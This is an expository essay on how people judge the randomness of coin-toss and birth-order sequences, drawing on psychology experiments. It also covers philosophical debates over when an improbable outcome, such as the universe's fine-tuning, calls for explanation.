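Robertson's test applies to coins if we plan to toss them again. When a coin has a constant but unknown bias, the number of heads in a given number of tosses is a sufficient statistic, so we can predict the next toss from it as well as from the exact sequence. If we know the coin is fair, no record of past tosses helps us predict the next one, so every grouping passes the test, including grouping sequences by how many tosses match HHTHTTHTTH.

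## Which groupings do people use when they judge sequences?

People who look at a row of ten coins notice how many are heads, but never how many match the sequence HHTHTTHTTH, even though there is no reason to prefer one count over the other when the coins are fair. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tried to find out what people compare when they call one sequence less likely than another.

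### Families with six children

In *Subjective Probability* (1972), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a survey of all the families with six children in a city. They told participants that the exact order of births was girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl (GBGBBG) in 72 families, and asked how many families had the order BGBBBB. If births are independent and boys and girls are equally likely, every exact order has a probability of 1/64, so the best estimate is 72. But 75 of the 92 participants gave a lower number, and the median estimate was 30. People also thought BBBGGG was less likely than GBBGBG, although both have three boys and three girls.

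Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how likely a sequence is by how representative it is, meaning how well it resembles the population it comes from and reflects the process that generated it. The birth order BGBBBB has too many boys to resemble a city where about half the children are girls, and BBBGGG looks too orderly for chance. People expect even short stretches of a random sequence to have these features, which Kahneman and Tversky called local representativeness. In coin tosses, people therefore expect roughly equal numbers of heads and tails and frequent switches between them, but not perfect alternation, which looks too regular.

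On this account, people compare each sequence with their idea of what chance looks like, so they don't need to group sequences. Kahneman and Tversky predicted that sample size would hardly affect these judgements, and their studies confirmed it. Someone who worked out the probabilities of groups would have to take sample size into account, because the probability of at least 60% heads is about 38% in ten tosses but only about 3% in a hundred.

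The wording of the birth question may have influenced the answers. In *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022) asked 388 students the question but reversed it for about half of them. They told this group that 72 families had the less representative order and asked about the other one. With the original wording, 71.5% of students judged the less representative order less common. With the reversed wording, only 16.9% did, and 56.9% judged it more common.

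Leong and colleagues' explanation is that speakers tend to use the more common thing as the standard of comparison, so listeners guess that the other thing is rarer. In a second experiment, students read that a collection had either 72 red marbles or 72 blue ones, and in both cases most guessed that there were fewer of the other color. In a third, the researchers told students which birth order was more common and asked which order they would give the figure for, 72, when writing to a friend. About nine in ten chose the more common one.

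Representativeness still seems to have a small effect. With the reversed wording, 21.3% of students in the second experiment judged BGBBBB to be less common than GBGBBG, while only 6.5% gave the corresponding answer about marbles. But most of the famous result depends on which sequence the question mentions first. This is also a problem for explanations based on grouping, since reversing the question doesn't change the size of any group.

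### Answering a question about groups

Some researchers in mathematics education think that people who give the wrong answer may be correctly answering a different question. BGBBBB is one of six orders with one girl, while GBGBBG is one of twenty with three girls. Someone who compared the sizes of these two groups would estimate 72 × 6/20, or about 22 families. But the number of girls can't explain why people thought BBBGGG less likely than GBBGBG, since both have three, so they would have to be grouping those orders by something else.

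Chernoff (2009), in *Subjective Probabilities Derived from the Perceived Randomness of Sequences of Outcomes*, looked for signs of such sorting in the reasons people gave. He showed 56 prospective primary school teachers five sequences of five coin tosses and asked which was least likely. Twenty-seven said that all were equally likely. Most of the others chose HHHHT, the only option with four heads. (The thesis's counts add up to more than 56, so the exact split is unclear.)

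Chernoff then gave 239 prospective teachers a new list in which every sequence had three heads and two tails. This time 197 of them, or 82%, said all the sequences were equally likely. Of the other 42 participants, 20 chose HTHTH as the least likely, 13 chose THHHT, eight chose HHHTT and one chose HHTTH. Nobody chose THHTH.

People who picked HTHTH mostly said that it was too patterned or that a coin rarely alternates every time. Many who picked THHHT mentioned its three heads in a row, and those who picked HHHTT often mentioned three heads followed by two tails. Chernoff argues that these reasons describe groups of sequences with the same number of switches, the same longest run, or both. HTHTH is one of only two sequences with four switches, so it would be the right answer if the question were about the number of switches.

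The argument works less well for THHHT. Ten of the 32 possible sequences have a longest run of three, but only two, including HTHTH, have a longest run of one. Someone who sorted by longest run should therefore have chosen HTHTH. Chernoff suggests that the people who chose THHHT disregarded HTHTH. They might also have been asking whether a sequence contains three heads in a row, which is true of only eight sequences, including THHHT. But if we choose a partition after hearing each person's answer, we can find one to suit almost any answer. Chernoff acknowledges that his conclusions are not certain.

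Renelle, Budgett and Jones (2022), in *A Consideration of Alternative Sample Spaces Used in Coin-Toss Problems*, designed a stricter test. They calculated the probability of each sequence's group under three partitions, then chose three pairs of sequences whose group probabilities differ under only one partition. The table gives these probabilities as numbers of sequences out of 32.

| Pair | Group sizes by heads and tails | Group sizes by longest run | Group sizes by switches |
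|---|---|---|---|
| HTHTH and HHHHH | 10 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| HTHHH and TTHTT | 5 and 5 | 10 and 14 | 12 and 12 |
| HHHTT and HTTTH | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 12 |

A group of 150 New Zealand secondary school teachers of mathematics and statistics judged which sequence in each of three pairs was less likely. For HTHTH and HHHHH, 137 said that both were equally likely, and 146 said so for each of the other two pairs. Only one teacher gave answers that fit the partitions on all three pairs. Across the second and third pairs, teachers chose one sequence as less likely only seven times, and five of those choices were the sequence in the larger group.

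This gives the group reading very little support but doesn't refute it. Teachers of statistics know the textbook answer, and hardly any gave a different one that the partitions could explain. People can also reason about groups and still answer correctly. Renelle and colleagues mention a student in a 1977 study who correctly said that two birth orders were equally likely, but reasoned that each had three boys and three girls. A better test would put the same three pairs to people with no training in probability and ask them to explain their answers. For now, the group reading is a plausible interpretation of some wrong answers, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of them.

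### Telepathy by radio

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested the idea that a sequence looks random when it is better evidence for a random process than for a regular one, as measured by the likelihood ratio. They used data from a 1937 telepathy experiment by the Zenith radio company. During several broadcasts, a group of psychics tried to transmit a random sequence of five symbols, each with two possible values such as heads or tails. Listeners mailed in the sequences they thought they had received. The 20,099 responses showed no sign of telepathy, but some sequences were much more popular than others.

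The model assumes that listeners chose one symbol at a time, preferring whichever would make the latest stretches of the sequence look more like fair tosses. If Hᵢ and Tᵢ are the numbers of heads and tails among the last i symbols, the odds that a listener writes tails next are

[(H₁ + 1)/(T₁ + 1) × (H₂ + 1)/(T₂ + 1) × …]^λ,

with one factor for each stretch back to the start. The number λ sets how strongly people respond, and a value of 0.6 fitted the data well. After one head, the probability of tails is then about 60%. It rises to about 75% after two heads and 87% after three.

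If we ignore which symbol comes first, there are 16 possible patterns. Leaving out strict alternation, the model ranked the popularity of the other 15 almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, and an ordinary correlation of 0.95. It badly overestimated strict alternation, predicting that about 16% of listeners would write a sequence like HTHTH, more than any other pattern, when far fewer did. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reasonably reply that alternation is itself a regularity that could be added to the model's list of rivals, though they suggested this after seeing the mistake.

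Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, propose that people are surprised by patterns they can describe more briefly than by listing every result. This would cover both runs and alternation without a separate rival explanation for each. But the length of a computer program is not very informative for a sequence of only five symbols, so the idea needs a measure of which short patterns people find easy to describe.

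We also can't tell from the Zenith data whether people weigh evidence or compare groups, because the model's measure of randomness ranks sequences of the same length by how many others have the same number of heads. Griffiths and Tenenbaum present this measure as an exact version of representativeness. To separate the two ideas, we need sequences of different lengths, such as the four heads and the jumble of 23 tosses discussed earlier.

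Griffiths and Tenenbaum also tested their account on birthdays by asking 93 students to rate, from 1 to 10, how big a coincidence various sets of birthdays would be. Four people born on 4 October are a much bigger coincidence than four born on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December, though the two sets of dates are equally probable by chance. The model compared chance with a list of regularities, such as birthdays close together, in the same month or on the same day of different months. It also allowed for some unrelated dates in the set.

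The rank correlation between the model and the students' average ratings was 0.94, and the ordinary correlation was 0.95 after an adjustment to the scale. The model underweighted birthdays in the same month. It also did not predict that larger sets of unrelated dates would seem more of a coincidence, perhaps because students had more chances to find a pattern in them. Another 120 students rated how random the same sets were, and their ratings were nearly the reverse of the first group's, with a correlation of −0.94.

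These results fit the evidence account well, but the researchers chose the list of regularities. Four birthdays on the same day belong to a small group of outcomes, so someone who compared groups would call them a big coincidence too.

### Four heads somewhere in twenty tosses

People often see short patterns as part of a longer series. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued in 2009 that people could correctly learn from this that some patterns appear in fewer series than others. In *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (2017), Warren, Gostoli and colleagues describe a person with limited memory as looking through a window that shows the last four tosses and moves along one toss at a time.

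In twenty tosses, a four-toss window has 17 positions. Each has a 1/16 chance of showing HHHH, so HHHH appears 1.0625 times on average, as does every other pattern of four. But HHHH appears at least once in only 47.8% of series of twenty tosses, compared with 64.3% for HTHT and 74.6% for HHHT.

The difference arises because occurrences of HHHH can overlap. Reimers (2017) explains in *Randomness in binary sequences* that the toss after HHHH has a 50% chance of completing another HHHH, whereas HHHT can't appear again for at least four tosses. Runs therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them. A series that contains HHHH has it 2.2 times on average, while a series that contains HHHT has it 1.4 times.

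"HHHH appears somewhere in twenty tosses" is a different event from "the next four tosses are heads". The next four tosses are as likely to be HHHH as HHHT, with a probability of 1/16 each. But the two patterns are not equally likely to appear somewhere in a sequence of five or more tosses. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, three contain HHHH and four contain HHHT.

Reimers writes that someone with this experience would have "some justification" for betting on tails after three heads. I disagree, because that is still the gambler's fallacy. More series contain HHHT than HHHH, but that doesn't help someone who has already seen the three heads.

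To test the account, Warren and colleagues showed twelve students 600 random 1s and 0s in blocks of twenty, then asked them to produce 600 of their own in the same way. The students produced each run of four identical digits only about 0.7 times per block, instead of the 1.0625 expected by chance, a shortage that researchers usually treat as evidence of bias. But the number of blocks containing each of the 16 four-digit patterns at least once closely followed the results of a random source, with a correlation of 0.97.

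This shows that people can be better at imitating chance than average counts suggest, but not that they learned to do so through a moving window. Someone who avoided very long runs would produce fewer overlapping copies of HHHH, while the number of blocks with at least one copy might hardly change. The students were also producing sequences, which may not involve the same thinking as judging them.

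The account requires people to remember whether a pattern appeared but not how often. Reimers points out that someone who counted every appearance would find HHHH and HHHT equally common. He also mentions a simpler explanation from the cognitive scientist Nick Chater, that people may see TTHHHHHHTT as two tails, six heads and two tails, and so miss that it contains HHHH three times.

The families in Kahneman and Tversky's question are harder for the account to explain, because each is a complete sequence of six births, with no longer series for a window to move along. People might be applying a habit learned from longer series, but this would explain their answers only if the habit favoured the sequences they judge more likely. In a series of twenty births, BGBBBB and GBGBBG are equally likely to appear somewhere, and BBBGGG is slightly more likely to appear than GBBGBG.

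### Five sequences with three heads

Chernoff's second list allows a more direct comparison of the accounts. His question didn't offer one sequence as a standard for judging another, so the explanation Leong and colleagues gave for the birth question doesn't apply. Every option has three heads, so the head count can't explain the choices either. The table compares the answers with the predictions of the remaining groupings and the window account. A smaller number in any of the last three columns means the sequence should seem less likely.

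| Sequence | People who called it least likely | Sequences with the same number of switches | Sequences with the same longest run | Chance of appearing in 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTHTH | 20 | 2 | 2 | 35% |
| THHHT | 13 | 12 | 10 | 42% |
| HHHTT | 8 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| HHTTH | 1 | 12 | 14 | 42% |
| THHTH | 0 | 8 | 14 | 40% |

All three columns correctly single out HTHTH, the most popular wrong answer, so only the other answers help us choose between them. If people counted switches, THHTH should have been as popular as HHHTT, and THHHT should have been less popular than both. The evidence account gives the same wrong predictions if its rival is a coin with an unknown tendency to switch. The window account makes THHTH the second least likely sequence, but nobody chose it.

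Only the longest run orders the sequences in a way that agrees with the answers. Representativeness can also explain that order, since perfect alternation and long runs both look non-random, but it doesn't predict which should look less random. The comparison uses only 42 answers, mostly from people who had heard of probability before.

The reasons people gave also suggest that they weren't all using the same grouping. Those who chose HTHTH talked about alternation, and many of those who chose THHHT talked about three heads in a row. If people notice different features, the totals could match an ordering by longest run even if nobody sorted all five sequences that way.

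## Does a striking outcome call for an explanation?

Knowing why a sequence looks unlikely doesn't settle whether something other than chance must explain it. Philosophers say that a fact "calls for explanation" if we have reason to believe it has an explanation other than chance, even before we have any idea what that explanation is. Some hold that every fact has an explanation, so HHTHTTHTTH calls for one as much as ten heads do. Others hold that no fact calls for one, and that we can only find out whether a fact has an explanation by investigating. In *Calling for Explanation*, a paper on extraordinary types of fact, Baras examines the view in between, that ten heads call for an explanation and HHTHTTHTTH doesn't. Anyone who takes this view has to identify a relevant difference between the two sequences other than their probability, which is the same for both.

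### Doubt about the circumstances

Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable result is surprising only if it makes us much less confident about the circumstances that produced it. We start to doubt that an ordinary-looking die is fair if it rolls ten fives in a row, but not if it rolls 1642346124, because we know of no believable way the die could favour that sequence.

In *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, Baras (2019) finds two separate ideas in Horwich's definition: that the result casts doubt on what we had assumed, and that some rival hypothesis makes the result highly probable. The first can hold without the second. Suppose we are 90% sure that a die is fair, and a result with an overall probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers our confidence to 50%. Then the result has a probability of only 1 in 200 if the die isn't fair.

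George Schlesinger objected that we can be surprised even when we have no doubts about the circumstances, and Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, made a similar objection. Suppose an oracle who is never wrong tells us that a die is fair, and we then roll ten fives in a row. We would have no doubts about the die, but we would be at least as surprised as we would be without the oracle's assurance.

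Baras replies that being surprised is different from having reason to look for an explanation. People who win a million dollars in a lottery are surprised, but they have no reason to think that anyone arranged it. After a thousand heads in a row, another head surprises nobody, though we still have strong reason to think that something explains the run. If we are certain that the die is fair, the ten fives are a coincidence, however startling. So the oracle example counts against Horwich's proposal as a theory of surprise, but not as a theory of when to suspect that an outcome has an explanation.

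Baras also objects that we need to limit which rival hypotheses count, because for any sequence we can imagine a being whose tastes would explain it perfectly. If we count only rivals with a reasonable prior probability, Bayes' rule already gives us reason to take them seriously, and we gain nothing by adding that the result calls for explanation.

Some philosophers want "calls for explanation" to be an independent reason for doubting a theory. Their argument would be circular if a fact called for explanation only because we already had grounds for doubt. Someone who just wants to know whether to be suspicious of ten sixes in a row doesn't face this problem. Horwich seems to have thought that surprising results had no special weight as evidence.

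### Improbable kinds of result

Schlesinger proposed in 1991 that a result calls for explanation if it is improbable both individually and as a kind. The rolls 12345612345612345612 and 21454523332651115654 are equally improbable, but the first belongs to the orderly kind, which is rare, and the second to the messy kind, which includes nearly every sequence.

An outcome can be of a rare kind without being orderly. Baras's paper describes a thrown stone that darts up, down, left and right at random instead of following a curve. Its path has no pattern, yet it clearly needs explaining, because stones hardly ever move like that. The example counts against the view that only orderly facts call for explanation, but it fits Schlesinger's account well.

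Schlesinger's account is close to Laplace's definition of an extraordinary event as one in a small class, and it has the same gap, because every outcome belongs to many kinds. The messy sequence above is the only member of the kind "exactly 21454523332651115654", which has a probability of about 1 in 3.7 million billion. It also belongs to the kinds "starts with 2145" (probability 1 in 1,296) and "has exactly five fives" (about 13%). The orderly sequence belongs to the kind "has an even sum", which covers half of all sequences. If any set of outcomes counts as a kind, every exact sequence calls for explanation.

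Schlesinger answered that working scientists can tell at once which kind an event belongs to, even if they can't say how. Baras's paper backs him up by arguing that we rely on natural kinds in other areas too, without a theory of what makes them natural:

- **Insurance.** A healthy 51-year-old who doesn't exercise wants to know his chance of living another 11 years. Insurers could use figures for all men of his age, for healthy ones or for recent years only. Nobody else shares all his characteristics, yet insurers make useful estimates.
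- **Knowledge.** A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, his parents would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would believe it either way. We still say that she knows he is well, because we judge her belief by the method she used, and this means sorting beliefs by method.
- **Induction.** We expect future emeralds to be green and not grue, although all the emeralds examined so far fit both descriptions.

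If we can pick out the relevant kind in these cases, Baras argues, we can probably do so for dice as well.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Insurers who sort their customers badly lose money, and people who expect grue emeralds will eventually see green ones. But someone who sorts fair tosses by how well they match HHTHTTHTTH will make bets as good as ours. We could borrow the kinds that have worked in induction, and say that "lands on the same face" is a better kind than "matches this list" because real dice can be loaded towards a face. That is a good reason, but it relies on loading as a rival explanation, and Schlesinger's account was supposed to work without one.

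The paper also admits that the account is hard to test. If a result seems to call for explanation, we can nearly always find a rare kind of result that includes it, and if it doesn't, we can deny that the rare kinds it belongs to are natural.

Harker proposed instead that a surprising result is one that goes against an expectation. This fits the stone even better, because a stone that flew in a neat zigzag would be just as odd as one that darted about. But any exact sequence of rolls was almost certain beforehand not to occur. If that counts as an expectation, every sequence goes against one. Baras suggests that we have expectations only about kinds of result, such as "the rolls will look messy". With some further assumptions, Harker's account then picks out the same results as Schlesinger's, so it has the same gap.

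### Results that matter to someone

In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman separate surprise from suspicion altogether. They treat surprise as an emotion that can be fitting, as fear is when we meet a dangerous bear. For surprise to be fitting, they argue, the result must be unexpected and must matter to the person surprised.

They illustrate this with a Tennessee couple, the Robinsons, who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Strangers have no reason to be surprised, since some ticket was likely to win and they don't care whose it was. The couple's friends should be very surprised, although the probability is the same. Strangers should be surprised too if the Robinsons had promised the money to research that then produced a vaccine, or if Nostradamus had predicted their win.

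A possible counterexample is a person who buys most of the tickets in a thousand-ticket lottery and wins with number 822. That number was very unlikely to come up, and the prize matters a great deal, but the win is hardly surprising. Baras and Na'aman reply that we should compare the result with the alternatives. A win with any of this person's other tickets would have mattered just as much, and one of their tickets was likely to win.

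This reply is a way of choosing a partition. It puts outcomes in the same cell if they make the same difference to the person, so all the buyer's tickets go together. We can choose the cells before the draw, and they will differ from person to person. Ruma Falk found in 1989 that people are more surprised by coincidences that happen to them than by those that happen to others, and some researchers called this an egocentric bias. On Baras and Na'aman's account, the extra surprise may be reasonable.

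The account is less convincing for patterns that don't affect anybody. Suppose the Robinsons won their $533 million on their 53rd anniversary, with their 533rd ticket, filled out at 5:33 pm. Baras and Na'aman call this surprising because the repetition is aesthetically striking. But a winner has hundreds of dates, addresses and numbers, and some of them were likely to match. If we compare the result with the alternatives, as we did for ticket 822, we should ask how unexpected it was to find any match this neat.

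Smith argued that a run of 92 heads from fair coins is unsurprising, because each head is unsurprising and, on Smith's principle, if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is unsurprising for both to happen. Baras and Na'aman reject this principle. They argue that unremarkable expectations about each toss don't combine into an unremarkable expectation about the whole run, and that events can matter together without mattering separately. In *Pride and Prejudice*, it matters little that Elizabeth Bennet attended a certain ball, or that Mr Darcy did, but it matters a lot that they both did.

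So 92 heads can deserve surprise even if we know the coins are fair. Most people would be surprised, but this kind of surprise gives them no reason to doubt the coins. It also depends on finding heads more interesting than matches with a list.

### Can we do without the idea?

Baras eventually gave up looking for a property that makes facts call for explanation. In his book *Calling for Explanation* (2022), which has the same title as the earlier paper, he treats the phrase as a figure of speech without a fixed meaning. He says in the first chapter, *Introducing an idea*, that he will argue that everybody should care about the idea but conclude that everybody should forget it.

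Baras had already attacked what he calls the striking principle. Under this principle, if a theory implies that a striking fact has no explanation, we have a reason to reject the theory or doubt the fact. People accept it because of examples such as a monkey that types "My name is Curious George", or pebbles that lie in rings on a beach in Alaska. But people can train animals and natural processes often produce simple shapes, so Bayes' rule applies to these examples as it does to a die that keeps landing on six. The striking principle adds nothing to this reasoning, and nobody has given a clear account of what "striking" means.

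In *Calling for Explanation*, a review of the book, Bhogal (2024) defends the idea with an example from physics. Radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 degrees above absolute zero, wherever we look. According to the standard theory of the 1960s and 1970s, some of the regions it comes from were too far apart ever to have affected each other, so the theory could explain the match only by assuming very special starting conditions. This was one of the main reasons physicists developed an alternative, the theory of inflation. If the temperatures had looked random, physicists would have been content to attribute them to whatever the starting conditions happened to be. Bhogal concludes that scientists treat some facts as more important to explain than others.

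Baras could treat the radiation like a coin that strictly alternates. An unknown physical process seems much more likely to produce equal temperatures than any particular jumble of temperatures, so equal temperatures are evidence for such a process. He thinks experience supports assumptions like this one. Bhogal suspects that this appeal to experience is circular, because we count past patterns as having a real explanation partly because we already refuse to attribute striking patterns to chance. Our record of successes therefore can't justify the refusal.

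For coins and dice, the charge of circularity is weak. We can cut open a loaded die or catch a cheat, and neither discovery depends on how striking the rolls were. Bhogal also points out that every simple pattern of tosses he has seen was due to chance. But those were presumably short patterns, which chance often produces, so we can learn little from them about a hundred tosses that alternate between heads and tails. The charge is more serious in cosmology, where we have no independent way to check most of the explanations.

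Bhogal takes an even stranger example from the book. Suppose we magnified subatomic particles and found a beautiful poem on every one, in a familiar language. We would be sure this had an explanation, although we have no experience of what writes on particles. Baras admits he has no full account of such cases, but denies that this gap is a reason to accept the striking principle. His reply is fair, and he could add that we have plenty of experience with poems and who writes them.

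This disagreement is part of a wider debate about whether good explanations deserve extra credit. Lange, in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, notes that many philosophers think a hypothesis earns credit only for what it predicts. Bhogal thinks judging explanations is a basic part of how we investigate the world and can't be reduced to probability.

This view has some merit, because a description of what happened can explain the details without explaining the pattern. In *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation*, Bhogal imagines drawing the number 11 from each of three urns. We can describe the result as "11, 11, 11" or, more coarsely, as "the same number three times". We can also describe Arbuthnot's birth records in two ways. A physical account of every conception in London would explain how many boys and girls were born each year, but boys outnumbering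 girls in all 82 years would still look like a huge coincidence. Evolution explains this coarser fact. More boys than girls die in infancy, and natural selection favours roughly equal numbers at the age when people have children, so more boys than girls are born.

We therefore often want to explain the cell rather than the exact outcome. But Bhogal doesn't say which outcomes count as a match, and thinks the answer probably lies in psychology. His account helps us recognise a good explanation once we have a cell, but leaves open how to choose the cell.

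### A universe that permits life

The choice matters most in the fine-tuning argument. Physicists have found that life would have been impossible if certain features of the universe had been slightly different, such as how fast it expanded after the Big Bang or how strongly its atomic nuclei hold together. *The Fine Tuning Argument Unmasked*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes how some people argue that it would be very surprising for the right values to come up by chance, so something must have selected them, presumably God. Derek Parfit, who thought the existence of evil ruled out God, preferred the explanation that there are many universes with different conditions.

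Parfit wrote that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible starting conditions would have allowed life. Other estimates are far smaller, including one of 1 in 10²²⁹ that Baras cites. Some critics deny that the range is so narrow. Even if it is, every possible universe has some exact set of conditions, and each set is extremely improbable. The argument for an explanation works only if "permits life" is a cell we have good reason to single out.

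Critics can say that we chose this cell because we are in it. If the universe had contained only gas and some rare kind of crystal, "permits crystals" would have been an equally improbable cell, but no observers would have existed to pick it out. On this view, we are like someone who paints yellow dots on whichever sides of the coins are showing after they land.

Defenders can reply that "permits life" isn't tailored to our universe the way the dots are tailored to the tosses. It covers every universe with life, including ones very different from ours, and someone could describe it without knowing any of our universe's actual values. They can add that a designer might care about living things, much as a cheat cares about sixes. John Leslie answered the objection that we couldn't have observed a universe without life. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen, he argued, couldn't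 have observed his own death either, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

The prisoner, however, knows a lot about marksmen. Suppose that chance gives a life-permitting universe a probability of one in a billion billion, and that a designer would make one with probability q. The likelihood ratio in favour of a designer is q times a billion billion. Even if q is one in a million, the ratio is a trillion. But we know from catching cheats how often they want sixes, and we have no such record for designers of universes. We also have no repeated trials from which to estimate how probable the different starting conditions were. Baras calls this the Humean objection, after David Hume, and thinks it explains part of the appeal of "calls for explanation". The phrase seems to let us draw conclusions about the universe without any experience of how universes begin.

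In his earlier paper, Baras grants that a universe with life is extraordinary, but argues that this doesn't favour any theory. Out of everything that might have existed, a universe with a designer seems just as extraordinary as one that happens to suit life, and so does a mechanism that keeps producing new universes. Some theists reply that God exists necessarily, so there were no alternatives, but Baras says he has never understood why we should accept that.

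His argument goes too far if it means that an improbable explanation never helps. Loaded dice are rare, but they are far more probable than a long run of sixes from a fair die. To apply the same reasoning to the universe, we would have to show that a designer or a universe-making mechanism is more probable than a lucky universe, and nobody has a reliable way to compare them.

The many-universes explanation depends on a further choice of cell, between "some universe permits life" and "this universe permits life". If each universe has a one in a billion billion chance of permitting life, then among a billion billion independent universes, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But the chance for any particular universe is unchanged. Roger White, who argues from fine-tuning to the existence of God, therefore denies that many universes would explain why this one permits life. Defenders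 answer that we could only have called a universe "this one" from inside a universe with life, so our universe isn't like a lottery ticket picked before the draw.

Harker concludes that our surprise at fine-tuning does not support the argument, which seems right. "Permits life" is a much better cell than one made for a single exact universe, but we have much weaker reasons to single it out than to single out ten sixes.

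### What may we believe before the tosses?

Baras's principle is about what to infer after a result, but Smith raises a similar problem about what to believe before 100 fair tosses. He describes three stances. The differential stance lets us rule out 100 heads but not an irregular sequence, such as one beginning HTTHTHTTTH. The lavish stance lets us rule out both, and the austere stance, which Smith prefers, lets us rule out neither.

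The lavish stance allows too much. If a probability above 90% is enough for belief, we may believe that there will be 42 to 58 heads, that there will be at least 44, that there will be at most 56, and that there won't be exactly 50. Together, these beliefs imply that there will be 44 to 56 heads but not 50, which has a probability of only about 73%.

Smith's austere stance follows from his theory of justification. On this theory, we are justified in believing something only if it would require more explanation if it were false than if it were true. Fair coins can land in any sequence, and no sequence requires more explanation than another, so we are not justified in ruling out any sequence, however remarkable.

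To avoid the same conclusion about weighing scales, Smith argues that scales, unlike coins, have a function. If a reading is far from the true weight, something has interfered with the scale, and that requires an explanation, whereas a hundred heads are not a malfunction.

But he admits that this defence is fragile. Suppose a cat is in a box that will fill with poisonous gas if 100 coin tosses produce one particular sequence, and otherwise the cat goes free. The chance that it dies is less than 1 in 10³⁰. On the austere stance, someone who knows about the device is not permitted to believe that the cat is alive after the tosses, only that it almost certainly is. Smith correctly points out that the differential stance has the same result if the fatal sequence is irregular. This shows that both stances are stricter than ordinary belief, since hardly anything we believe about the world is more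 probable than the cat's survival.

The differential stance also has to explain why we may rule out sequences by counting heads. Smith's yellow dots make this difficult. If we expect roughly 50 heads, we should expect roughly 50 dots as well, but learning about the dots tells us nothing new about how the coins will land. With several colours of dots, the expectations can even contradict each other. Smith gives an example with four coins:

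| Colour of dot | Coins with the dot on the heads side | Coins with the dot on the tails side |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Green | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Pink | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

On average, a result has two heads and two dots of each colour, but no result matches all of these averages. For example, HHTT has two heads but four yellow dots.

### Belief that depends on the question

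Some philosophers accept that what we may believe depends on the partition. Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow, whose theory Smith discusses, treat a partition as a question relevant in the context. If the question is how many heads there will be, they start with the most probable number, 50, and add the next most probable numbers until their total probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, we may believe that there will be 42 to 58 heads, but nothing more precise.

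Hannes Leitgeb reaches a similar view by a different argument in *The Stability of Belief* (2017). He holds that a rational belief must be stable as well as probable, meaning that it would stay probable if we learned anything we haven't ruled out. Suppose we want to believe that the result will fall in some set of cells, and "probable" means above 50%. The worst news we could get is that the result is either in the least probable cell of our set or outside the set. The belief stays probable after this news only if that cell is more probable than everything outside the set combined.

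For head counts, the smallest set that passes this test is 25 to 75. The probability of exactly 25 heads is about 1 in 5.2 million, slightly more than the probability of fewer than 25 or more than 75, which is about 1 in 5.5 million. Exact sequences are all equally probable, so a set that leaves out even one of them fails.

| Question | Strongest belief for Goodman and Salow (90%) | Strongest belief for Leitgeb (50%) |
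|---|---|---|
| What will the exact sequence be? | None | None |
| How many heads will there be? | 42 to 58 | 25 to 75 |
| How many yellow dots will there be? | 42 to 58 | 25 to 75 |
| Will it be HTTHTHTTTH… or not? | It won't | It won't |

On either theory, if we ask how many heads will come up, we may rule out 100 heads but not the irregular sequence, provided that it has a fairly ordinary number of heads. If we ask whether that particular sequence will come up, we may rule it out too. We may not combine beliefs from different questions, so we cannot rule out every sequence one at a time and conclude that none will occur.

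Smith objects that whether an action is rational can't depend on which question we are asking. If the question is how many heads there will be, Goodman and Salow's theory still seems to give him a reason to swap lottery tickets with Bruce. Leitgeb's test does the same for tickets with 24 and 25 heads.

A defender can answer that someone considering a swap should ask which of the two tickets will win, if either does. This question has three possible answers, and on both theories the strongest belief is that neither ticket will win, so there is no reason to swap. But if we acted on that belief, we would have no reason to keep a ticket either. A ticket is worth keeping because of its probability of winning, which is the same for every sequence.
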